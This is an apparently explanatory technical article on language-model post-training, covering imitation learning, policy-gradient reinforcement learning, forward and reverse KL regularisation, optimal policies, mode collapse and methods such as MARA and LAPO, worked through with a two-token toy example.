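# Combining imitation and reinforcement learning in language model fine-tuning

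## Background: imitation, reinforcement learning and KL divergence for language models

A large language model first learns to predict text from a large general corpus. Developers then train it further towards a narrower goal, such as following instructions or solving mathematics problems. This second phase, called fine-tuning or post-training, relies mainly on imitation and reinforcement learning. In imitation, the model learns to reproduce responses written by a person or a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers have usually run imitation first and reinforcement learning second, but a growing number of methods combine them in a single phase. These methods often penalise the model for moving away from a fixed reference model, usually measuring the difference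 with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

### The language model as a policy

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one and appends it. The probability of a whole response y is therefore the product of its next-token probabilities:

π(y|x) = ∏ₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

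In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the state as the prompt plus the text so far and the action as the next token. Each token becomes part of the next state, so changing one early token can alter which states the model reaches later.

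In a toy example, responses have two tokens, each either A or B, so there are four possible responses. The student, which is the model in training, gives each token probability 0.5 at both steps. The teacher, a fixed second model, gives A probability 0.8 at the first step. At the second step, it gives A probability 0.9 after an A and 0.5 after a B. Only BB earns a reward.

| Response | Student | Teacher | Reward |
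|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0 |
| AB | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | 0 |
| BA | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 0 |
| BB | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 | 1 |

The student's average reward is 0.25 and the teacher's is 0.10. Real teachers normally outscore their students. This example uses a lower-scoring teacher so that imitating the teacher conflicts with maximizing reward, because a combined method only has to choose between the two when they conflict.

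### Supervised fine-tuning

A demonstration is a response that the policy should learn to reproduce. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the log-likelihood of demonstrations. With d for the distribution they come from, the loss is

L(SFT) = −E[log π(y|x)] = −E[Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)], with (x, y) drawn from d.

The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per token. Each term is conditioned on the demonstration's earlier tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. Robotics researchers call the same procedure behaviour cloning.

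The SFT loss contains no reward term. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) notes that SFT fits the frequencies of the demonstrations and does not separate correct from incorrect ones. If the toy student imitates the teacher perfectly, its probability of BB falls from 0.25 to 0.10, and its average reward falls with it. Developers can use reward to filter the data before training. In *Retaining by Doing*, for instance, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) took responses from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and kept only the correct ones. In the toy case, that filter would leave only BB.

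### Reinforcement learning, the policy gradient and the baseline

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward over the policy's own responses:

J = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from π(·|x).

A response that the policy generates during training is a rollout. The reward r may come from a learned model of human preferences or from a program that checks the answer. Either way it arrives as a bare number, with no derivative to follow back into the text. The policy gradient gets round this. J is a sum of π(y|x) r(x, y) over all responses, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so

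∇J = E[r(x, y) ∇log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π(·|x).

To estimate the gradient of the expected reward, one samples a response, computes the gradient of its log-probability and multiplies by the reward. Since log π(y|x) is a sum over tokens, a single reward at the end gives every token in the response the same weight, including tokens that did not affect the outcome.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this gradient with the SFT gradient, which, as a direction of ascent, is E[∇log π(y|x)] over demonstrations. Both gradients average the vector ∇log π(y|x), but they weight it differently and take the text from different sources. Zhao and colleagues call training on-policy when the current policy generated the text, and off-policy when the text came from anywhere else. SFT on human demonstrations is off-policy, and so is training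 on rollouts from an earlier version of the same model.

The raw estimate is noisy, and the standard remedy is to subtract a baseline b from the reward:

∇J = E[(r(x, y) − b) ∇log π(y|x)]

The difference r − b is the advantage. The average of ∇log π(y|x) over responses is zero because it equals the gradient of their total probability, which is always 1. Subtracting b therefore leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged. In the toy case, let z be the student's log-odds of B at the first token. The derivative of log π with respect to z is +0.5 if that token is B and −0.5 if it is A. Without a baseline, a BB rollout gives an estimate of 0.5 and the other three responses give 0, so the average is 0.125. With b = 0.25, BB gives 0.375, BA gives −0.125, and AA and AB give 0.125 each. The average is still 0.125, but the variance drops from 0.047 to 0.031.

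The argument holds only if b is independent of the reward it is subtracted from, as *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) states explicitly. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) satisfy this condition with a leave-one-out baseline: they draw several rollouts for each prompt and compare each rollout's reward with the average reward of the others. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, subtracts the average reward of the whole group, including the rollout itself, and then divides by the group's standard deviation. Including the rollout in the average only multiplies the leave-one-out difference by (G − 1)/G, where G is the group size.

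### Forward and reverse KL

KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. The average has to run over samples from one distribution or the other, and the choice matters a good deal. With π_ref for the reference model, which in the toy case is the teacher:

Reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))], with y drawn from π.

Forward KL: KL(π_ref ‖ π) = E[log(π_ref(y|x) / π(y|x))], with y drawn from π_ref.

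Both divergences are zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. SFT minimises the forward KL from the demonstration distribution, which is the reference, to the policy. Chen and colleagues write the SFT loss as this divergence plus the entropy of the demonstrations, which does not depend on the policy.

Four possible students, measured against the toy teacher with natural logarithms, show how the two directions come apart:

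| Student (AA, AB, BA, BB) | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform: 0.25 each | 0.479 | 0.487 |
| Teacher without BB: 0.80, 0.089, 0.111, 0 | 0.105 | infinite |
| Nearly always AA: 0.997, then 0.001 each | 0.311 | 1.037 |
| Always AA: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.329 | infinite |

In the forward direction, the term for BB is weighted by the teacher's fixed probability of 0.10, while the ratio inside the logarithm grows without limit as the student's probability shrinks. In the reverse direction, the term is weighted by the student's probability, so it vanishes when that probability reaches zero.

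Reverse KL still rises when the student drops a response, but only indirectly, because the lost probability goes to the remaining responses, which then have more probability than the teacher gives them. If a student keeps the teacher's relative probabilities on a subset of responses and drops the rest, its reverse KL is −log w, where w is the subset's total probability under the teacher. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the version of this result for a single component of a mixture. Dropping BB, which has 10% of the teacher's probability, gives a reverse KL of 0.105. Dropping a response with 0.1% would give only 0.001, even if it were the only correct response.

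Researchers therefore call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability. These labels describe how a constrained student tends to behave. A student that can represent the teacher exactly and is trained to the optimum matches the teacher under either divergence. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that these conditions rarely hold for a small student with a large vocabulary. *MiniLLM* (2023) argues for reverse KL in this situation because a small student that has to cover everything puts probability on text the teacher would never generate. As an exception to the mode-seeking tendency, *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) shows that in the limit of a flat teacher distribution, reverse KL becomes equivalent to forward KL and raises the student's entropy,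 although reverse KL did not raise entropy on average in its language-model experiments.

Chen and colleagues used two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for a new task, to test whether reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, causes more forgetting than forward KL. With a single-peaked policy, it did. By the time the policy had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new peak, forward KL had lost 0.64 of the overlap with the old one and reverse KL had lost 0.70. With a two-peaked policy, reverse KL caused less forgetting, because it moved the spare peak to the new task and left the old one largely unchanged, while forward KL lost 0.12. They consider the two-peaked policy the closer analogue of a language model, which seems right, though a language model is far more complex than a pair of bell curves.

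### What SFT lacks on its own

SFT computes its loss on prefixes from the demonstrations, but at deployment the model continues from prefixes it wrote itself, including any mistakes. This mismatch is usually called exposure bias or distribution shift. Only a fifth of the toy teacher's responses begin with B, so only a fifth of the demonstrations train the second token after a B, yet the untrained student begins with B half the time. If no demonstration contained a given mistake, SFT would not directly train the model to recover from it.

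How much damage it does is less clear than the literature often implies. In the classical analysis, a learner that disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of steps along the expert's trajectories can fall short of the expert's total reward by an amount of order R·H·ε, where H is the number of steps and R the largest possible total reward. If every step can earn up to 1, then R = H and the loss can grow with the square of H. DAgger, a 2011 algorithm, lets the learner act and asks the expert what it would have done in the states the learner reached. Li, Li and Liu (2025), in *A Note on Hybrid Online Reinforcement and Imitation Learning for LLMs*, cite theory in which this reduces the growth from quadratic to linear, provided the expert can recover from a single bad step. On-policy distillation applies the idea to language models by having a teacher supply next-token probabilities on the student's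 own rollouts.

But Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the quadratic growth is not inherent in imitation from a fixed dataset. They analyse behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, which SFT uses. For a deterministic expert that the model class can represent, the shortfall is of order R·log|Π|/n, where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies in the class. The length H does not appear in this expression, so longer responses need not be harder to imitate when the only reward is a pass or fail at the end. Their small experiments on language generation mostly agreed with this result.

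That result depends on the model being able to represent the expert. In *Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) drop this condition and construct a case where maximum likelihood performs badly even with unlimited data and no exposure bias. One parameter serves two contexts, a common one and a rare one with probability 1/H. The rare context adds to the log loss at each of its H tokens, which is enough to pull the shared parameter away from the value that suits the common context. The best available parameter has an error of order 1/H (in squared Hellinger distance, a bounded measure of the gap between two distributions), while the error of the maximum-likelihood parameter does not shrink as H grows. Likelihood training therefore multiplies the best achievable error by a factor proportional to the length. The construction uses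 a very simple model, and the researchers note that it is still disputed whether exposure bias matters in practice. A safer, narrower criticism of SFT is that it never trains on the model's own mistakes and cannot distinguish the errors that reduce reward from those that don't.

### What reinforcement learning lacks on its own

On-policy training does cover the model's own mistakes, but it can only reinforce a success that the model has already produced. With a pass-or-fail reward and a group of rollouts for each prompt, a group in which every rollout fails has an average reward of zero, so every advantage is zero and the reward contributes no gradient. A group that succeeds throughout is equally uninformative. *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the chance that a group of G rollouts contains both outcomes when each succeeds with probability p:

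1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ, which is about G·p when p is small.

With eight rollouts, the toy student has a 90% chance of getting a mixed group at p = 0.25. After it imitates the teacher perfectly, p is 0.10 and the chance is 57%. At p = 0.001, the chance is 0.8%.

Many hard problems fall at that low end. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) ran the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B-Instruct on DAPO-MATH-17K, a standard set of mathematics training problems. The model produced at least one correct rollout in 32 attempts on fewer than half of the problems. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' book, describes a run on a task too hard for the model, in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps.

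Better credit assignment does not fix a run that starts with no rewards. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to find paths on star-shaped graphs with ten branches of ten nodes, a task it never solved before training. Plain reinforcement learning failed, as did three methods that score intermediate steps or encourage varied answers. One of these, VinePPO, scores each step by how much it changes the chance of eventual success, so every score is zero when every continuation fails.

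Mixing in easier graphs worked when they had five branches of five nodes, but not when they had only two branches or branches only two nodes long, because the model then learned shortcuts that didn't help on the hard task. In mathematics, Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems sped up early progress on the hard set, but performance then levelled off below what training on the hard problems alone achieved. Easier practice seems to help when it exercises the missing skill, but it is not obvious how to tell in advance whether it does.

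Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, give the theoretical counterpart for a simplified class of models. Their coverage coefficient is the largest ratio, over responses, of the best policy's probability of giving a response to the starting model's. Informally, this is the number of samples needed to get a good response by chance. Active exploration can reduce the number of reward queries below this figure, but when the KL penalty is weak, the learner must still generate at least on the order of that many samples. Demonstrations are the obvious way to improve the starting model's coverage, but Prakash and Buvanesh deliberately excluded them to test the reinforcement learning methods alone.

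## The combined objective and its optimum

The combined objective adds either a reverse-KL or a forward-KL term to the reward. Using forward KL amounts to training on reward and the SFT loss together. If the policy can take any form, one can write down the optimum for each version, and the two optima differ in ways that matter for training.

### Reward minus a reverse KL

The reverse-KL objective, which Li and colleagues write with the signs flipped as a cost to minimise, is

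maximise λ E[r(x, y)] − KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π(·|x).

The weight λ is the amount of divergence, in nats (units of KL with natural logarithms), that one unit of reward is worth. At λ = 0 the best policy is a copy of the reference. To find the best policy for other values, define

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y|x) exp(λ r(x, y)),

where Z sums over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for log π_ref and substituting it into the objective gives

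λ E[r] − KL(π ‖ π_ref) = log Z − KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on the policy, and the last KL is zero only when π = π*. So π* is the unique optimum, and log Z is the highest value any policy can reach. If the policy class does not contain π*, the best policy in it is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) therefore treats the whole procedure as matching a target distribution. According to *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), this equivalence holds only with the KL penalty, so it does not describe current reasoning recipes that omit the penalty.

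In the toy example, if the teacher is the reference and λ = ln 9 (about 2.20), the exponential factor is 9 for BB and 1 for everything else, and Z is 1.80.

| Response | Teacher | Teacher × exp(λr) | Optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| AB | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.044 |
| BA | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.056 |
| BB | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

At the optimum, expected reward is 0.50, up from the teacher's 0.10, and the KL from the teacher is 0.51 nats. The objective is 0.588, compared with 0.220 for an exact copy of the teacher and 0.070 for the untrained student. A policy that always wrote BB would receive the full reward, but its objective would be −0.105 because its KL from the teacher is 2.30 nats.

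With a pass-or-fail reward, the formula reduces to a statement about odds. If the reference succeeds with probability p₀ and the optimum with probability p, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) + λ.

Here the odds of success rise from 1:9 to 1:1. The probabilities of the failing responses all shrink by the same factor, so AA remains nine times as likely as AB.

The formula applies to whole responses, but a language model produces them token by token. The teacher starts with B 20% of the time and the optimum does so 55.6% of the time, even though no reward arrives until the second token. After a B, the average of exp(λr) over the teacher's continuations is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and after an A it is 1. Multiplying the teacher's probabilities by these factors gives 0.2 × 5 = 1.0 for B and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for A, so the optimum starts with B with probability 1.0/1.8 = 55.6%. To reach the optimum,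 a model has to predict accurately at every token how well the continuations from there will turn out, which is easy with two tokens and very hard with ten thousand.

### λ, β and the two readings of the reference

Dividing the objective by λ gives

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref), with β = 1/λ.

This is the standard KL-regularised objective set out in *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025). The toy value λ = ln 9 corresponds to β = 0.455. The two forms have the same optimum, but their gradients differ in size by a factor of λ, so a learning rate tuned for one may not suit the other.

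The effect of β depends on how often the reference already succeeds. Dymetman calculates that for the optimum to succeed 90% of the time, β must be 0.23 if the reference succeeds 10% of the time and 0.45 if it succeeds half the time. If the reference already succeeds 90% of the time, no reward term is needed and β is infinite. Within a single run, the same β therefore affects easy and hard prompts differently. At β = 0.455, the success rate rises from 10% to 50% on a hard prompt and from 90% to 98.8% on an easy one.

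Li and colleagues distinguish two roles for the reference model. In most RLHF work it is an anchor. The policy starts as a copy of the reference, usually a model that has been through SFT, and the KL term limits drift away from it. In their own framework the reference is a target, a stronger teacher for the policy to approach. The objective has the same form in both cases, but the first training step differs. An anchored policy starts with a KL of zero, so the KL term has no gradient at that step and only the reward moves the policy. With a teacher as the reference, the KL term provides a gradient from the first step, even on a prompt where every rollout fails.

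The toy student starts 0.479 nats from the teacher, and the optimum is 0.511 nats from the teacher, so perfect training would leave the student slightly further away than it started. It would still learn from the teacher, because after an A it would match the teacher's next-token probabilities exactly. It would differ from the teacher only at the first token and after a B, where the choice of token affects the reward. If the anchor were the untrained student instead of the teacher, the same λ would give BB a probability of 0.75.

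Li and colleagues suggest starting with a small λ and raising it steadily, so that imitation dominates early and reward dominates later. They offer this as a natural curriculum but report no experiments on it.

A teacher can also be too confident to serve as a good reference. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022), which is not about language models, describes an ablation that fixed the average action of a reference policy at a level worth 60% of optimal performance and varied only the spread around it. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL terms and the policy gradients exploded, and returns stagnated or collapsed. A language-model teacher that gives almost no probability to a token the student often writes would create the same kind of large log-ratio, though the ablation does not show how serious the problem would be for language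 models.

### Reward plus the likelihood of demonstrations

The forward-KL objective replaces the reference model's probabilities with a set of demonstrations:

maximise E[r(x, y)] + μ E[log π(y|x)],

where the first average runs over the policy's responses and the second over demonstrations drawn from d. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, write the second term as −μ KL(d ‖ π), which differs only by a constant. No teacher probabilities are necessary, so the objective works with text written by people or by a model whose internals are unavailable.

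Its gradient is the ordinary policy gradient plus μ times the SFT gradient, so Lv and colleagues conclude that the two can be trained together "without intrinsic conflict". The two terms can still have opposing gradients, even though the combined objective has a single optimum. For the untrained toy student, the reward gradient with respect to the log-odds of starting with B is +0.125. The SFT gradient with respect to the same quantity is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, because the teacher starts with B less often than the student. With μ = 1, the sum is −0.175, so the student initially moves away from the only rewarded response.

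To find the optimum for one prompt, introduce a multiplier ν for the condition that the probabilities sum to 1 and set the derivative with respect to each π(y|x) to zero:

r(x, y) + μ d(y|x) / π(y|x) = ν, so π*(y|x) = μ d(y|x) / (ν − r(x, y)).

As long as some demonstration earns the highest available reward, ν has to lie above that reward. The sum of the probabilities falls steadily as ν grows, so exactly one value makes it equal to 1. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, prove the general version and note that ν has no closed form. With pass-or-fail rewards it comes from a quadratic equation. In the toy case with the teacher as d and μ = 1,

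0.9/ν + 0.1/(ν − 1) = 1, which gives ν = 1.316.

BB then has probability 0.1/0.316 = 0.316, and AA, AB and BA have probabilities 0.547, 0.061 and 0.076. The reverse-KL objective with λ = 1 gives BB a probability of only 0.232.

Multiplying the derivative condition by π and summing over responses shows that ν is the expected reward plus μ. The optimum can therefore be written as

π*(y|x) = d(y|x) / (1 − A/μ), with A = r(x, y) − E[r],

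where A is the advantage of the response under the optimal policy. When the reward is weak compared with μ, this is close to d × (1 + A/μ), and the reverse-KL optimum has the same approximation with β in place of μ. The two objectives therefore nearly agree under a heavy KL weight and separate as the weight falls:

| Weight on KL (β or μ) | Probability of BB, reverse KL | Probability of BB, forward KL |
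|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.109 | 0.110 |
| 1 | 0.232 | 0.316 |
| 0.455 | 0.500 | 0.618 |
| 0.1 | 0.9996 | 0.911 |

The forward-KL optimum earns more reward than the reverse-KL optimum at moderate weights and less at small weights. The log-likelihood of the demonstrations falls without limit as the probability of any one of them approaches zero, even if that demonstration is wrong. The total probability of the wrong demonstrations therefore shrinks only in proportion to μ, whereas under the reverse-KL objective it shrinks exponentially in 1/β. A developer with many flawed demonstrations would have to filter them or make μ very small.

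### Responses that the reference never gives

The reverse-KL optimum multiplies the reference's probability for each response by a factor, so a response with zero probability under the reference still has zero probability at the optimum for every λ. The forward-KL objective does not impose this restriction, because KL(d ‖ π) stays finite when the policy π assigns probability to responses that have zero probability under d.

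Suppose the demonstrations are the teacher's responses with BB removed. Under the reverse-KL objective, the optimal policy gives BB zero probability and the expected reward is zero. Under the forward-KL objective, it gives BB probability 1 − μ when μ is below 1, and zero otherwise. At μ = 0.5, for example, BB gets half the probability, and the other half goes to the demonstrated responses in their original proportions.

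GX-Chen and colleagues show that, in general, the optimal policy gives probability to responses outside the demonstrations only if one of them has a higher reward than every demonstrated response, and only if μ is small enough. A learner that sees only a fixed dataset cannot check whether such a response exists. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) note in *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* that, for rewards between 0 and 1, the data may therefore not determine the optimum when μ is below 1, unless rewards on seen responses carry information about unseen ones. Rollouts avoid this problem because the policy can generate unseen responses and have them scored.

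Under this condition, if each mathematics problem has one correct demonstration, the exact optimum is to reproduce that demonstration every time, whatever the value of μ. The demonstration already earns the full reward, and other correct solutions earn the same reward but add nothing to the likelihood. Real training stops far short of this optimum, and the model shares its parameters across prompts, so reward still affects what it learns. But the model's ability to go beyond the demonstrations comes more from generalisation and incomplete optimisation than from the optimum.

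The zero-probability barrier is also weaker in practice, because language models compute probabilities with the softmax function, which turns raw scores (logits) into positive numbers. A reference model therefore gives every response some probability. If the only correct response has a reference probability of one in ten billion, the reverse-KL optimum gives it a probability of 50% at λ = 23, or β = 0.043. Developers often use a smaller β than that, so the remaining obstacle is sampling the response in the first place.

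The forward-KL term is mode-covering, but it covers only the modes that appear in the demonstrations. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves for mixtures of bell curves that a model fitted to data from only some of the components ends up with zero weight on the rest. If d is a narrow set of mathematics solutions, the likelihood term does nothing to preserve the model's ability to translate or summarise.

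OpenAI's InstructGPT, published in 2022, is an early example of a likelihood term that addresses this problem. Its developers maximised

E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))] + γ E[log π(x)],

where the first average runs over the policy's responses and the second over text from the pretraining corpus. The objective contains both directions of KL: a reverse KL to the SFT model as an anchor, and a likelihood term with weight γ that plays the part of μ. The likelihood term was for general text, not demonstrations of the task. The developers added it because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some public language benchmarks, and they found that it repaired those losses better than a larger β did.

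### KL as a limit

Instead of choosing a price for divergence, a developer can set a limit K:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K.

The standard method attaches a multiplier β ≥ 0 to the constraint and maximises E[r] − β(KL(π ‖ π_ref) − K). Since βK does not depend on the policy, the optimum for each β has the same form as before, proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The last step is to find the β at which the KL equals K. In the toy case, a limit of 0.51 nats gives β = 0.455 and an expected reward of 0.50, while a limit of 0.10 nats gives β = 0.88 and an expected reward of about 0.26.

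The multiplier β is also the rate at which the optimal expected reward rises with the KL limit. Raising the limit from 0.51 to 0.52 nats would raise the expected reward by about 0.0046. The rate falls as the limit grows, and at 2.30 nats the policy can write BB every time, so the limit no longer binds and β reaches zero. Dymetman describes the same relationship by fixing the expected reward instead of the KL. For each level of expected reward, the corresponding optimum is the policy with the least KL from the reference, and any policy with a higher expected reward has a larger KL.

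The right β for a given limit is unknown before training, so early work adjusted it on the way. According to the RLHF Book, the first paper to apply RLHF to language models set a target KL and updated β with a feedback rule:

βₜ₊₁ = βₜ (1 + 0.1 eₜ), where eₜ = (KL − KL_target) / KL_target, clipped to between −0.2 and 0.2.

When the policy is too far from the reference, β rises and pulls it back. The clipping limits each change to 2%, so doubling β takes about 35 updates. An early version of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2017, used a cruder rule that doubled or halved β when the KL strayed too far from its target. With such controllers, runs with different random seeds end up with the same KL, which makes their rewards comparable. According to the textbook, practitioners have since returned to a small fixed β, and many recipes for reasoning models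 have no KL term at all.

### How the optimum can collapse onto one answer

A developer might expect the KL term to preserve the variety of the reference's answers. GX-Chen and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, show that the objective itself often favours a policy with little variety, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. Their argument rests on the ratio between two responses under the reverse-KL optimum, in which Z cancels:

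log(π*(y₁) / π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂)) / β.

If the reference finds two answers equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001 the better one becomes about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. A learned reward model seldom gives two good answers exactly the same score, so a small β puts nearly all the probability on one answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves a related theorem about solution strategies. Once the gap between the best and second-best reward is large enough relative to β, the optimum puts nearly all its probability on one strategy. This holds for both KL and Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative.

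If the rewards are equal, as they are for any two correct answers under a pass-or-fail check, the last term vanishes and the ratio is the same as under the reference. If AA earned the same reward as BB in the toy example, AA would remain 7.2 times as likely as BB at every β. The same holds for the forward-KL optimum, which divides d by the same number for both responses. Lowering the KL weight therefore cannot make a rare correct solution more likely relative to a common correct one.

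When responses differ in both reward and reference probability, β determines which one the optimal policy favours. GX-Chen and colleagues gave an example where the reference policy favoured an answer with reward 0.75 over one with reward 1.0, and predicted that the optimal policy's preference would flip at β = 0.132. In simulation, it flipped between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

They also trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2 in a set format, and gave both answers a reward of 1. All but one of the runs with ordinary KL regularisation ended up giving a single answer, usually 1, which the base model already preferred. In theory, the exact optimum keeps the base model's ratio between the two answers. This explains why training did not even them out, but not why the less common answer disappeared or why some runs settled on 2. Something in the training process must have contributed.

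Dymetman's analysis offers one possible explanation for the loss of variety. With pass-or-fail rewards, the exact optimum approaches the reference model filtered for correctness as β falls to zero, which keeps all the variety among correct answers. A policy with limited capacity may be unable to represent this filtered model. Memorising one correct answer is much easier, and when β is small, any gain in correctness outweighs the loss of variety.

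Dymetman tested this on sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, where a sequence was correct if its first and last tokens matched. The policy conditioned only on the previous token, so it could not directly match the last token to the first. At λ = 5 it put 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at λ = 10 it put 97% on one of them. The other six correct sequences held about 49% of the filtered model's probability. Other equally limited policies came much closer to the filtered model, but the one selected by forward KL was correct only 39% of the time, barely above the base model's 35%. So the limited policy had to trade variety against correctness. He also found that a policy able to represent the filtered model collapsed at large λ, because the steep reward gradient early in training concentrated its probability. This is closer to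 what happened with the 1s and 2s.

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to reverse KL's mode-seeking and proposes an approximate forward KL towards the reward-weighted target within each group of rollouts. Changing the divergence can help if the target is varied and the policy cannot match it, but it will not restore variety if a reward gap has already concentrated the target on one answer. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) presents KL regularisation as a guarantee against collapse, because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response the reference can produce. This rules out collapse only in the sense that no such probability reaches zero, and a response with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will still never appear in practice.

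GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the target by changing the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), takes the responses in a batch whose reward passes a threshold and picks the one that the reference finds most likely, z. Every other response y above the threshold then gets the reward

r(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)).

The bonus exactly offsets the reference's preference, so all good responses are equally likely at the reverse-KL optimum. In the toy variant where AA and BB are both correct, BB would get a bonus of β ln 7.2, or 0.90 at β = 0.455.

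On the task with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced both answers at nearly equal rates. In open-ended chat with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, MARA scored 1.45 with reverse KL and 1.60 with forward KL on a reward model not used in training, while GRPO scored 1.32. The standard errors are about 0.1, so only the forward-KL gain over GRPO is clearly larger than the noise. MARA treats every response above the threshold as equally desirable, which suits a reliable checker better than a reward model that can give high scores to bad answers.

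### Averaging logits instead of penalising KL

A reference model can also shape the policy without a KL term. Gan and Zhu (2026), in *LAPO*, average the logits of the model in training with those of a frozen SFT model at every token:

z_mix = (1 − α) z_θ + α z_ref, which gives π_mix ∝ π_θ^(1−α) π_ref^α.

The mixed policy generates the rollouts, and GRPO updates only z_θ. Because the probabilities multiply, a token needs a reasonable probability under both models to be sampled often. With α = 0.5, the mixed policy for the untrained toy student and the teacher would start with B a third of the time and write BB with probability 0.167, between the student's 0.25 and the teacher's 0.10.

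The reverse-KL optimum is also a product of the reference and an exponential of the reward, but its reference factor is fixed. In LAPO, a flexible enough model can learn logits that cancel the frozen model's contribution, so the ideal optimum is the same as for plain reward maximisation. The SFT model influences where training starts and which responses the policy explores. Gan and Zhu see this freedom as an advantage because the trained model can make up for the SFT model's weaknesses. They also recognise that the trainable logits could grow until they outweigh the reference. If that happens while the SFT model is still more accurate than the trained one, their adaptive version can set α to 1.

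They compared LAPO at α = 0.5 with GRPO at β = 0.01 on three sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct, from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. LAPO improved accuracy by 7% to 15% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and by 2% to 5% on a school mathematics set and a general knowledge test. With the 3-billion-parameter model, LAPO also beat GRPO without a KL term on MATH. Adjusting α during training made little difference.

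These comparisons do not isolate the effect of dropping the KL term, because the LAPO scores are for the mixed policy, which runs two models at test time, while GRPO produces a single model. Averaging helped even before any reinforcement learning. On the school mathematics set, the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 0% in the required format and the SFT model 39.8%, but their average solved 55.6%. Gan and Zhu propose distilling the mixture into a single model to restore normal speed. They caution that their account of why LAPO beats KL regularisation may not fully explain the gap.

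## The gradient: an exact token-level part and a sampled long-range part

The formula for the optimum is impractical to use directly because the constant Z is a sum over every possible response. Training instead follows the gradient of the reverse-KL objective, which has two parts at each position. One depends only on the next-token probabilities of the policy and the reference, so it can be computed exactly. The other depends on how the rest of the response turns out, so it has to be estimated from rollouts. Li and colleagues call these the dense term and the sparse term.

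### Deriving the two terms

Let hₜ be the prefix at position t, meaning the prompt and all the tokens before yₜ. Each token has a cost, its log-ratio of policy to reference:

cₜ = log π(yₜ|hₜ) − log π_ref(yₜ|hₜ)

The total cost of a response is C = Σₜ cₜ − λ r(x, y). Its average over rollouts is KL(π ‖ π_ref) − λ E[r]. This is the negative of the reverse-KL objective, so training minimises it.

The policy affects this average in two ways. It determines how often each response occurs, and it appears inside every cₜ. The product rule therefore gives two pieces:

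∇E[C] = E[C ∇log π(y|x)] + E[∇C]

The next steps rest on the fact that justified subtracting a baseline, applied to a single token. For any fixed prefix, the score function sₜ = ∇log π(yₜ|hₜ) averages to zero over the next token:

E[sₜ | hₜ] = Σᵥ ∇π(v|hₜ) = ∇1 = 0

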